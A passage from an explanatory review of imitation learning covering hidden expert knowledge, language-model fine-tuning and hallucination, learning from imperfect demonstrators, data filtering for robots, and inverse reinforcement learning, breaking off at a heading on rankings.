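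- Intent: the expert followed a detailed route, but the learner received only one target point and tended to steer straight at it, even towards an obstacle. The new learner receives the previous, current and next points. Its network also takes them in earlier, where it can combine them with what the sensors show.

The first two changes should be made together, because an expert that merely ignored hidden pedestrians would pass the van at full speed and teach the learner to do the same.

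The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m.

| Set-up | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Learner trained on the old expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the learner can perceive | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters the network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
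| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Larger, more varied dataset and more sensors | 62 | 95.2 |
| The new expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The learner's network and the amount of data are the same in the first two rows, so the gain of 11.5 points on long routes comes from the expert's behaviour, even though the new expert scores no better than the old one on those routes. On short routes the same change gained only 1.4 points. The work on intent added another 8 points on long routes, but most of that came from rearranging the network rather than giving it more information. It also made the learner stray from its route more often, because the learner no longer snapped back towards the target.

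In a town the learner had never seen, the full system scored 2.65, more than double its predecessor's 1.08 but still far below the old expert's 36.3. Nguyen and colleagues also report gains on three benchmarks built from real driving data. These gains are weak evidence about the redesigned expert, because the training for those benchmarks used only the simulator's labels of what is in the scene, not the expert's driving. It is still unknown whether the approach would work with human demonstrators, whose habits are harder to change than a rule-based program.

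### Working out what the expert knew

Even if nobody can change the expert, the learner may be able to infer the hidden fact during a run. A driver who can't see that a road is icy will find out within a few bends. But a learner with access to its history also sees its own past actions, which caused the problem in the braking example.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, use a small game to explain how this goes wrong. One of five levers is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one, and the learner has to find out from a noisy signal after each pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is wrong 40% of the time. The learner picks lever 1 at random for its first pull, and the signal is negative.

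A cloned learner has trained only on the expert's histories, so it treats the pull as if an expert had made it. Lever 1 gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and each other lever gets 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.015. The learner is now 86% sure of lever 1, although it chose that lever at random and the signal has just marked it as wrong. A learner that ignores its own choice and uses only the signal gives lever 1 a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.6. Its confidence in lever 1 correctly falls from 20% to 14%.

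In the experiments, cloning sometimes repeated its first random choice for 2,000 steps and was right a fifth of the time. Small changes in the noise determined whether it worked. It worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because each choice was then weaker evidence. The method that trained on the learner's own histories matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

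Swamy and colleagues prove that interactive methods, with either an expert to query or an environment to practise in, can match the expert's average reward over long runs if history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. The van scene meets neither condition, because the pedestrian appears too late and the mistake is permanent. They also argue that interaction is necessary to rule out this kind of repetition. If they are right, purely offline remedies lack strong guarantees.

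Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, do obtain a guarantee from recordings alone, but they need stronger assumptions. They separate what only the expert knows from noise that neither party sees. An airline's pricing expert, for example, knows about seasonal demand when setting a profit margin, but fluctuating operating costs then move the actual price. The recorded action at step t is

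aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

where π_E is the expert's policy, sₜ the state, uₜ the expert's private knowledge and eₜ the noise. The noise affects the states too, so plain cloning mistakes some of its effect for the expert's policy.

The solution borrows a tool from economics, the *instrumental variable*. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of fuel prices. In holiday season, ticket prices and sales rise together, which can make it look as if high prices cause sales. Fuel costs move ticket prices but affect sales in no other way, so they expose the true effect of price. In imitation, the instrument is the learner's older history. If the noise at one step is independent of the noise k steps earlier, then history up to step t − k is unrelated to the current noise but still helps to predict the current state. The learner looks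 for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where hₜ is the history up to step t. In words, the policy's actions must equal the recorded ones on average, given the older history. The method requires noise that simply adds to the action, and an upper limit on k. The longer the noise lasts, the less the older history reveals about the current state.

Even when all this holds, the result is only the expert's average action given the history, which in the van scene is a tenth of full braking. An instrument can remove noise, but the learner still can't tell whether a pedestrian is there.

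### Language models that learn to guess

The writer of a fine-tuning example often knows facts that the model has not learned. If the example states where an obscure chemist was born, the model can't infer the birthplace, but it can lower its loss by naming a plausible town. This trains the model to produce plausible answers without teaching it when it has enough information to answer.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. In one multiple-choice dataset, the correct answers to questions the model knew little about were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, the less the fine-tuned model knew, the closer its answers came to that split. In another experiment, they changed the target answer to "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions only, and the model learned to give that answer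 when a new question was unfamiliar. It did not learn to make this distinction when the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random.

A learner can therefore do worse after training on correct demonstrations than after training on less accurate ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning a model on Wikipedia biographies with fine-tuning it on biographies it had written itself. A small classifier filtered the model-written biographies, using the model's internal activations to remove claims in which it appeared to have low confidence. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text produced biographies in which 55% of claims were supported, compared with 77% when it was fine-tuned on its own filtered text. The two fine-tuned models declined to answer about equally often, and the researchers matched the number of claims in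 the training texts, so neither refusals nor the amount of training information explains much of the difference.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on sets of answers that differed in the share of claims the base model could already recall. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. Across 500 requested biographies, 51.8% of claims were supported if the model had known all the training claims, 39.5% if it had known half and 39.1% if it had known none, so training on half unfamiliar claims reduced accuracy about as much as training on only unfamiliar ones. The model trained only on familiar claims refused 214 of the 500 requests, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, and gave fewer correct facts in total. It is more accurate partly because it skips people it knows little about.

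Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, disagree that imitation is the main cause. They count wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that training on unknown facts of one type, such as people's university subjects, more than halved accuracy on facts of that type that the model already knew.

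If a learned habit of guessing caused this damage, any unknown fact should do about as much harm as any other. Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. Learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were random identifiers. New facts apparently overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. This is strong evidence against guessing as the explanation for forgetting. Both accounts can still be right, because the experiment didn't test how models respond to questions they could never answer, which is where Kang and colleagues found guessing.

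Reasoning models offer a closer parallel to the driver who sees over the van. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model solve mathematics problems with and without access to the solution. With the solution, it wrote far shorter answers and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per answer, compared with 183 without it. They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the loss of expressed doubt, but the guided answers also left out most of the working, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

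A teacher that always succeeds may still teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with an example in which a student writes random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's string and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. Given only the bits the student has written so far, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best imitation is to keep choosing bits at random. With ten bits, the student succeeds 0.2% of the time both before and after training.

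Researchers have begun to limit what such teachers pass on, much as Nguyen and colleagues limited their driving expert. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes one method that ignores the teacher's predictions where they differ too much from the student's. Another gives the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the solution, but has so far improved accuracy only very modestly.

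## What does a learner copy when the demonstrations are imperfect?

Suppose a task offers ten actions at each step and only one is right. The experts see everything the learner sees, but they choose the right action only 60% of the time and spread their other choices evenly over the remaining nine, at about 4.4% each. Behaviour cloning learns these frequencies. If the learner samples its actions from them, it is right 60% of the time, like the experts, but if it always takes the most common action, it is right every time. In a task that needs ten right actions in a row, sampling succeeds in 0.6% of runs, while always taking the most common action succeeds in all of them.

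Now suppose that 60% of the experts' choices are the same wrong action and the other 40% are right. A learner that samples actions at the experts' frequencies is right 40% of the time, and one that takes the most common action is always wrong. In both this case and the previous one, the experts choose one action 60% of the time, and the recordings contain no label marking it as right or wrong.

### Slips, shared errors, mixed skill and averaging

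A slip is a random error, as when a driver's hand jerks the wheel. Slips vary from one occasion to the next, so with enough data the intended action stands out. A shared error, such as rolling through stop signs, is the same every time, so more data makes the learner more likely to copy it.

Real datasets usually mix people of different skill, and what a learner copies depends on what mistakes the weaker ones make. Suppose one driver in five always chooses the right action and the other four choose at random among ten actions. The right action then has a frequency of 28% and each wrong one 8%, so the most common action is still right. If the other four all make the same mistake instead, the most common action is wrong.

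Demonstrations can also mislead a learner even when all of them are good. If some drivers pass a fallen tree on the left and others pass it on the right, a learner that averages their steering hits the tree. Filtering out low-quality demonstrations would not help, because both groups drive well. The learner needs either a policy that can represent both options, such as a diffusion policy, or data with one of the two groups removed.

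### Outperforming every demonstrator

The opening example shows that a learner can beat all of its experts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. They consider one decision at a time, unlimited data, and k experts who contribute equally to every kind of situation. Cloning then learns the average of the experts' policies. If R is the expected reward,

R(learner) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k

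and an average is never larger than its largest member. A learner that samples from what it has learned therefore can't beat the best expert.

The remedy is to lower the *temperature*, a setting τ that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices. The usual method raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. In the example with scattered errors, the right action goes from 60% to 95% at τ = 0.5 and approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. In the example with the shared mistake, the right action falls from 40% to 31% at τ = 0.5 and approaches zero as τ does.

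Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner sampling at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert exactly when always taking the experts' most common action would. They describe this as a majority vote among the experts, though the right action only has to be more common than any other. A learner can outperform a single expert it copied if that expert's mistakes are random. Experts can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose one expert is perfect in half of all situations, another is perfect in the other half, and each chooses at random among ten actions in the rest. Each expert is right 55% of the time, but their most common action is always right.

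#### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of human games from the website Lichess. One network trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The networks received no picture of the board and no rules, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

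With τ at 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of about 1450 for the network capped at 1000, but either figure is far above the rating of any player in that network's training data. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

For the network capped at 1000, the improvement was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weak players playing sensibly until they blunder, each in a different way. Nearly every position after about move 15 is unique, so for most of a game the network can't take a literal vote and has to generalise from similar positions.

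Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest group's network failed to improve on its players because 1500-rated players do not play like noisy 2000-rated ones, whereas 1000-rated players play roughly like 1500-rated ones with added noise. In positions common enough to measure, the players' moves became less varied as the rating cap rose. This evidence covers only three networks and mostly opening moves, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures helped several language models answer reading-comprehension questions, but they did not compare those models with the people who wrote the training text. They stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

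According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, imitators are not meant to outperform the expert unless the method adds a mechanism for doing so. In the chess experiment, the only addition was a change in how the network picks moves from its learned probabilities.

#### Later tests with invented facts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places so that they could control exactly what each simulated expert knew. They gave each expert a mixture of true and false beliefs, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature one, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

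People who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so it is often unrealistic to assume that their errors are independent. The vote can still work if people write mostly about what they know. If 60 experts share a mistake, but the 40 who are right write about the question twice as often, there are 80 right answers for every 60 wrong ones, and the most common answer is right. In the corresponding experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas, and wrote more often about those areas. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the experts wrote more strictly within their own areas.

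Specialisation also removes the limit on plain sampling, since the experts no longer contribute equally to every situation. For example, if a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, each scores 50% on a test split evenly between the fields. If each writes 90% of the material on their own field, a learner that samples from this material scores 90%.

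Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first step and another knew the second. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The model could recall nearly all the individual facts, so the difficulty was in combining them.

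### What identifies the good data?

If 60 recordings show action A and 40 show action B, the recordings are equally consistent with either action being right. Any method that weights or filters demonstrations needs extra information or an assumption to decide between the two, and it goes wrong when that information or assumption is wrong.

The simplest assumption is that most of the data is good. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that robust imitation learning relies on this. It would pick A whether or not A was right.

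Another option is to have someone score part of the data. IC-GAIL, a 2019 method, uses confidence scores to determine how much each demonstration counts. Suppose a reviewer gives the 40 right choices a confidence of 0.9 and the 60 mistaken ones 0.1. The weighted counts are 36 and 6, so the learned probability of the right action is now 86%. These scores are expensive to collect at scale. People can also rank whole demonstrations, and a learner can infer a reward from the rankings. Weighted GAIL needs no human scores because it takes its weights from GAIL's discriminator, but it relies on the discriminator being nearly optimal early in training.

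ILEED, a method published by Beliaev and colleagues in 2022, estimates each demonstrator's skill separately for each state, so that a driver can be good in town and poor on motorways. For a finite list of actions A, it models demonstrator i as

πᵢ(a|s) = qᵢ(s) × π*(a|s) + [1 − qᵢ(s)] / |A|

where π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of actions and qᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's skill in state s. The experts in the opening example have a skill of 0.56, because 0.56 + 0.44/10 = 0.60. ILEED fits the skills and the best policy together, by finding the values that make the recorded actions most likely.

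The formula assumes that mistakes are uniformly random. If six drivers always choose A and four always choose B, it can't represent the six as unskilled drivers who share a habit, so the fitted policy favours A. Pan and colleagues call this assumption restrictive because real mistakes usually follow a pattern. For example, a person can struggle with one skill without acting at random overall.

### Using the differences between demonstrators

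Pan and colleagues propose LEOS-IL, a method for learning from demonstrations whose errors follow a pattern. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one good and one poor, in different, unknown proportions. A demonstrator's skill is the share of its state-action pairs that come from the good policy.

Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data and have skills of 0.9 and 0.1. A pair from the good policy then has a 90% chance of having come from the more skilled demonstrator, and a pair from the poor policy has a 10% chance. A network that learns to guess who produced each pair has therefore also learned to separate the two policies. Since the skills are unknown, LEOS-IL estimates them along the way:

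1. Give each demonstrator a random skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a network to score each pair with the probability that it came from the good policy. The scores and the assumed skills together must predict who produced each pair.
3. Set each demonstrator's skill to the share of its pairs that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the skills come out nearly equal, start again with new random values.
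5. Show an expert a few scored pairs. If most of the scores are wrong, swap "good" and "poor" everywhere.

The last step is necessary because the data would look the same if the two policies' labels were swapped and the skills of 0.9 and 0.1 became 0.1 and 0.9. The expert only has to say which of the two groups of pairs is the good one. Pan and colleagues used five queries in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well. Asking several is still safer. In one test with mostly poor data, the scores were right for about 90% of pairs, so a single pair picked at random would give the wrong answer about one time in ten, while a majority of five would do so less than one time in a hundred.

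This approach can handle the shared mistake in the opening example if some experts make it more often than others. If every expert makes it 60% of the time, guessing which expert produced a pair doesn't help.

The learner then trains by reinforcement learning in the environment. Its reward for a pair with score f is −log(1 − f), which grows as the pair more closely resembles the good policy's behaviour. Meanwhile, the scoring network continues training, with the learner's behaviour as examples of poor behaviour, and the method keeps updating which demonstrations it treats as good. Pan and colleagues prove that the learner recovers the good policy if the scores are exact and, roughly, if no policy can earn more by concentrating on a few high-scoring pairs.

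The tests of LEOS-IL used four simulated robots and six demonstrators, who supplied 5,000 pairs each. The good policy was fully trained, and the poor policy was an early version of it. When skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL earned at least twice the return of any other method trained on the same data. The table gives the average returns for a harder test, where skills ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15 and nine pairs in ten were poor.

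| Robot | Good policy | Poor policy | GAIL on good pairs only | Best rival on all data | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 5,542 | 1,473 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 9,194 | 3,976 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 244 | 49 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 554 | 3,533 | 1,140 | 2,962 |

LEOS-IL came much closer to the good policy than its rivals did, with hardly any human help. But the experimenters also gave it the true share of good demonstrations, 10%. When they set the share to 20% on the Ant robot, the return fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Underestimating the share is much safer, since setting it to 5% did almost no harm.

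How LEOS-IL compares with its rivals also depends on when training stops. In the test with a wide range of skills, cloning and ILEED peaked at 329 and 345 on Swimmer, above LEOS-IL's 305, but fell to about 20 by the end of training. Knowing when to stop them would have required the true reward. On the other three robots, LEOS-IL scored well above even their peaks.

A larger doubt is that the data came from exactly the kind of mixture that LEOS-IL assumes. Pan and colleagues did not test the method on demonstrations from humans, who make different mistakes from one another.

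### Filtering demonstrations for robots

Much of the evidence on human demonstrations comes from robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2021. Six people together recorded 300 demonstrations with a simulated robot arm for each of two of its tasks, placing a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each demonstration is labeled better, okay or worse. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) reports that the 2021 study found removing the worst demonstrations could improve the learned policy considerably.

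Sojib and colleagues repeated the exercise with a current diffusion-based learner. They also used a newer dataset of the same tasks from 15 lay users, whose demonstrations are longer and contain more trial and error. In each case they discarded half the data, either by the human labels or by an automatic score of their own. These are the success rates when the learner received the state directly:

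| Demonstrations | All data | Best half by human label | Best half by automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| robomimic, can | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| robomimic, square nut | 87% | 85% | 90% |
| Lay users, can | 31% | 71% | 86% |
| Lay users, square nut | 44% | 73% | 79% |

Filtering can now add little on robomimic, but on the lay users' data it raised success by 29 to 55 percentage points. When the learner worked from images instead, success with the lay users' data was much lower, but filtering still helped. On the nut task, for example, filtering with the automatic score raised success from 21% to 34%.

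Sojib and colleagues also asked five residents of a retirement facility to demonstrate opening a microwave with a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, separately on each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations. The average success rate was 15% with all the demonstrations and 38% after dropping the worst-scoring 40%. The success rate rose for all five participants, though the individual figures are rough because each model had only 20 trials.

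The automatic score is meant to measure jerkiness. It splits the path of the robot's hand into frequencies and adds up the power at all of them, on the assumption that poor demonstrators move erratically. As defined, however, it doesn't measure this. By a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, the total power of a signal x over T steps is

T × Σ x(t)²

which would be the same if the positions came in a random order. It mostly increases with the length of the recording and the hand's distance from the origin of the coordinates. The score probably works because novices who keep correcting themselves take longer. That is still useful, but a slow and careful demonstrator would score badly too.

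Some imperfections in demonstrations are harmless. In a scheduling problem described in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, the expert was an optimisation program. Stopping it once its solution was within 2% of the best possible roughly halved the computation, and the learner's solutions were about as good as before.

#### Measuring what each demonstration does to the learner

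Smoothness, speed and human ratings are proxies for whether a demonstration improves the learner. Two recent methods try to estimate this improvement directly from how each demonstration changes the network's parameters during training.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, start with a few demonstrations known to be good. Training on an example should improve the network's predictions on a good demonstration if both push the network's parameters in a similar direction. The method, QoQ, averages this similarity over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the highest averages.

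With ten known-good demonstrations, QoQ raised a real robot's success rate at grasping a banana to 86.7%, compared with 56.7% for the best rival method. The bad recordings in that test, 40 out of 100, were outright failures, which are easier to detect than clumsy successes. Lee and colleagues also specified how many recordings the method should keep. The known-good demonstrations also set the standard for what counts as good. If all ten showed drivers passing a tree on the left, recordings of drivers passing it on the right would probably score badly.

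*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) scores demonstrations using trial runs with known outcomes. A policy trained on all the data first runs 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation. For every action in those runs, CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy choosing it. It then raises a demonstration's score for contributing to actions in successful runs and lowers it for contributing to actions in failed ones.

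Selecting data with CUPID can reveal a problem that inspecting the demonstrations would not. In one task, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third picked it up and moved it first, and both strategies worked. The experimenters then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy had learned only to slide, the more common strategy, and failed every time. A policy trained on the data CUPID selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. A filter that favours predictable demonstrations did not help, because it rated the pick-up demonstrations lower for being more varied.

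The evidence for CUPID is mixed. When Sojib and colleagues compared it with their own score, CUPID did worse than no filtering in three of four settings with lay users. On the nut task, the success rate was 44% without filtering and 27% with CUPID. Agia and colleagues warn that CUPID's estimates can be noisy when there are few trial runs.

It is also unclear how much data to discard, and the amount varies widely between tasks. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the robomimic data was enough for a simple lifting task, while removing almost any demonstration of the nut task made the policy worse. Even a clumsy demonstration can show how to recover from a mistake, whereas a perfect one has no mistakes to recover from.

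## Can a learner work out what the expert was trying to do, and do it better?

Filtering and weighting only select from what the demonstrators did. Another approach is to infer what they wanted and then look for a better way of getting it. A passenger who watches a beginner stall at every junction can tell that the beginner wants to pull away smoothly, even if the beginner never manages it. Similarly, *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from the demonstrations. The learner can then train on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

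A reward may also carry over to new circumstances better than a policy does. For example, a policy copied from a driver who always takes the bridge will still head for it on the day it closes, whereas a learner that has inferred a reward for getting home early can look for another route.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The bridge recordings also fit a driver who likes the view from the bridge. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. Early methods picked the reward in the set under which the observed policy beat other policies by the widest margin.

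Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. The two explanations for taking the bridge also lead to the same route, at least until roadworks make the bridge slow. A driver who then switches to the tunnel evidently cares about time.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this into a method that lets the learner choose the conditions for each new demonstration. A robotics lab could vary the friction or weight of an object, for instance. The researchers cite earlier proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different transition functions can determine the reward, but those proofs assume that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour follows from the expert's reward. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times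 fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

### Noisy rationality

The simplest assumption is that the expert always acts optimally, which makes no allowance for mistakes. The usual alternative is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a|s) = exp(β × Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s,b))

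Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β measures how reliably the expert picks better actions. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose a driver takes the better of two routes 73% of the time. With two options, the formula makes β times the gap in value equal to log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. If β = 1, the better route is worth 1 point more. If β = 3, it is worth only 0.33 points more, because a more reliable driver needs a smaller gap to choose it this often. The recordings determine only the product of β and the gap, so the learner has to get β from somewhere else.

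Now suppose the driver takes the worse route 73% of the time out of habit. The same calculation gives the same gap with the sign reversed, so the learner concludes that the driver prefers the worse route.

### Which wrong models of the expert are tolerable?

No simple formula describes human behavior exactly, so it matters which errors in the formula are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for learners with unlimited data. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

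| Model of the expert | Harmless errors if only the best policies matter | Harmless errors if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | The model cannot recover the ranking even when it is correct |
| Noisily rational | Any, provided the expert's likeliest action in each state is the best one | A wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

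The optimality model fails on the first example. A driver who takes only the best actions would use both routes only if they were equally good, so the learner infers that they are, even though the driver took one 73% of the time and the other 27%.

The noisy-rationality model works much better, but it requires the expert's most likely action to be the best one. A clone that always takes the expert's most common action needs the same condition to succeed, so with unlimited data from the same environment, inferring the reward leads to the same behaviour as this simpler method.

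The whole ranking matters when the learner can't get the best option every time. Suppose the driver chooses carefully on weekdays (β = 3) and carelessly at weekends (β = 1), and takes the better route 73% of the time in both cases. The true reward gap between the routes is 0.33 on weekdays and 1 at weekends, but a learner that assumes a single β infers that the gaps are equal. It still picks the better route every day, but if it can pay the toll on only one day, it has no reason to prefer the weekend, when the better route gains three times as much.

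#### Small errors with large effects

The learner also has to assume a discount factor, which measures how much less the expert values a reward one step later. A nearly correct discount factor is not guaranteed to give a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In 2022 they had presumed that it would.

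An invented example shows why. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, and the driver's reward gains two extra terms: 990 points for entering a café and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. Discounted by one step, the penalty is worth −990, so the two terms cancel and the learner can't tell from behaviour whether they are there. If the driver's real discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only −980, and every visit to the café earns 10 points. The reward that looked equivalent to the true one now favours entering and leaving cafés repeatedly. With a smaller error in the discount factor, larger bonuses and penalties would have the same effect.

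Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the assumed transition probabilities, and another for errors in the observed policy. For example, if a driver takes the bridge on 50.1% of trips, a tiny recording error could turn this into 49.9% and reverse the inferred preference. Their measure of error ignores the overall size of the rewards, so a reversed preference counts as the largest possible error even when the driver barely cared. The results also describe the worst case over all possible rewards. A learner that favors small, simple rewards would probably not invent the café bonus, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards might help, provided the true reward remains among them.

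Villin and colleagues obtain a milder result in November 2026 by assuming more. In their setting the learner knows the transition probabilities, rewards have a bounded size, and the learner ignores any part of the reward that the demonstrations can't reveal. The expert may be mistaken, but has to behave in every environment as if pursuing one reward that is close to the true one. Up to constants, their lemma then gives

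learner's shortfall ≤ sampling error + expert's shortfall

More demonstrations reduce the sampling error in the bound, but not the expert's own shortfall. The lemma therefore rules out the runaway errors of the café example without guaranteeing that the learner will do better than the expert.

In this lemma, a wrong β can make the learner perform worse, although it is harmless in Skalse and Abate's theorem. Villin and colleagues have the learner act with the same kind of randomness as the expert, so the scale of the reward affects how often the learner makes mistakes. The loss in performance grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it is up to four times as large when the assumed β is 20% off as when it is 10% off.

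### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the learner can't avoid assuming the expert's biases by working them out from the data as well. In their model, the learner observes only a person's behaviour, which is produced by a reward and a *planner*. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases.

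Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward. A driver who rolls through stop signs may want to save time and judge the risk well, want to be safe but be careless, or want to crash but choose actions that avoid it. Watching the driver in more towns doesn't help, because each explanation can fit the driver's behaviour there too. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy the learner adopts could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

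In most of science, simplicity rules out such contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann define the simplicity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that describes them, and find three contrived pairs that are close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs the observed behaviour.
- The person gets one point for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
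- The person loses one point for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each needs little beyond a description of the behaviour, which any correct explanation has to produce anyway. A fourth problem is that, whatever the true pair is, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of its reward gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Simplicity therefore can't be relied on to distinguish what people want from its opposite.

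Their last step is a conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the contrived ones. In one experiment they cite, the final digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, even though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds.

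#### Replies to the argument

A natural objection is that the same argument would imply that the laws of nature can't be discovered, yet physicists do discover them. Physicists also explain a single record, the history of the universe, by two unknowns, the laws and the starting conditions. A "law" that lists every event would fit that history with any starting conditions, but it would be far longer than the real laws and starting conditions combined. Similarly, if a planner and a reward really generate a person's behaviour, the shortest description of that behaviour may use them, and then no contrived pair can be much shorter.

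This reply answers the conjecture well, but it leaves the reversed pair about as short as the true one, and the choice of programming language can decide which is slightly shorter. People may also have no single reward that drives their behaviour. The shortest description of that behaviour might then consist of habits and reflexes, with no reward, and the shortest pair that fits could easily be contrived.

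A more practical reply is that a learner can rely on more than simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. They conclude that people must share assumptions about reasonable behaviour, and that a learner needs some of these too.

The problem hardly matters for pure imitation. A learner that rewards itself for doing whatever the driver does will copy the driver, which is what cloning does. To improve on the driver, the learner has to treat some of the driver's behaviour as a mistake, and it needs outside information to know which part.

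### Learning from rankings

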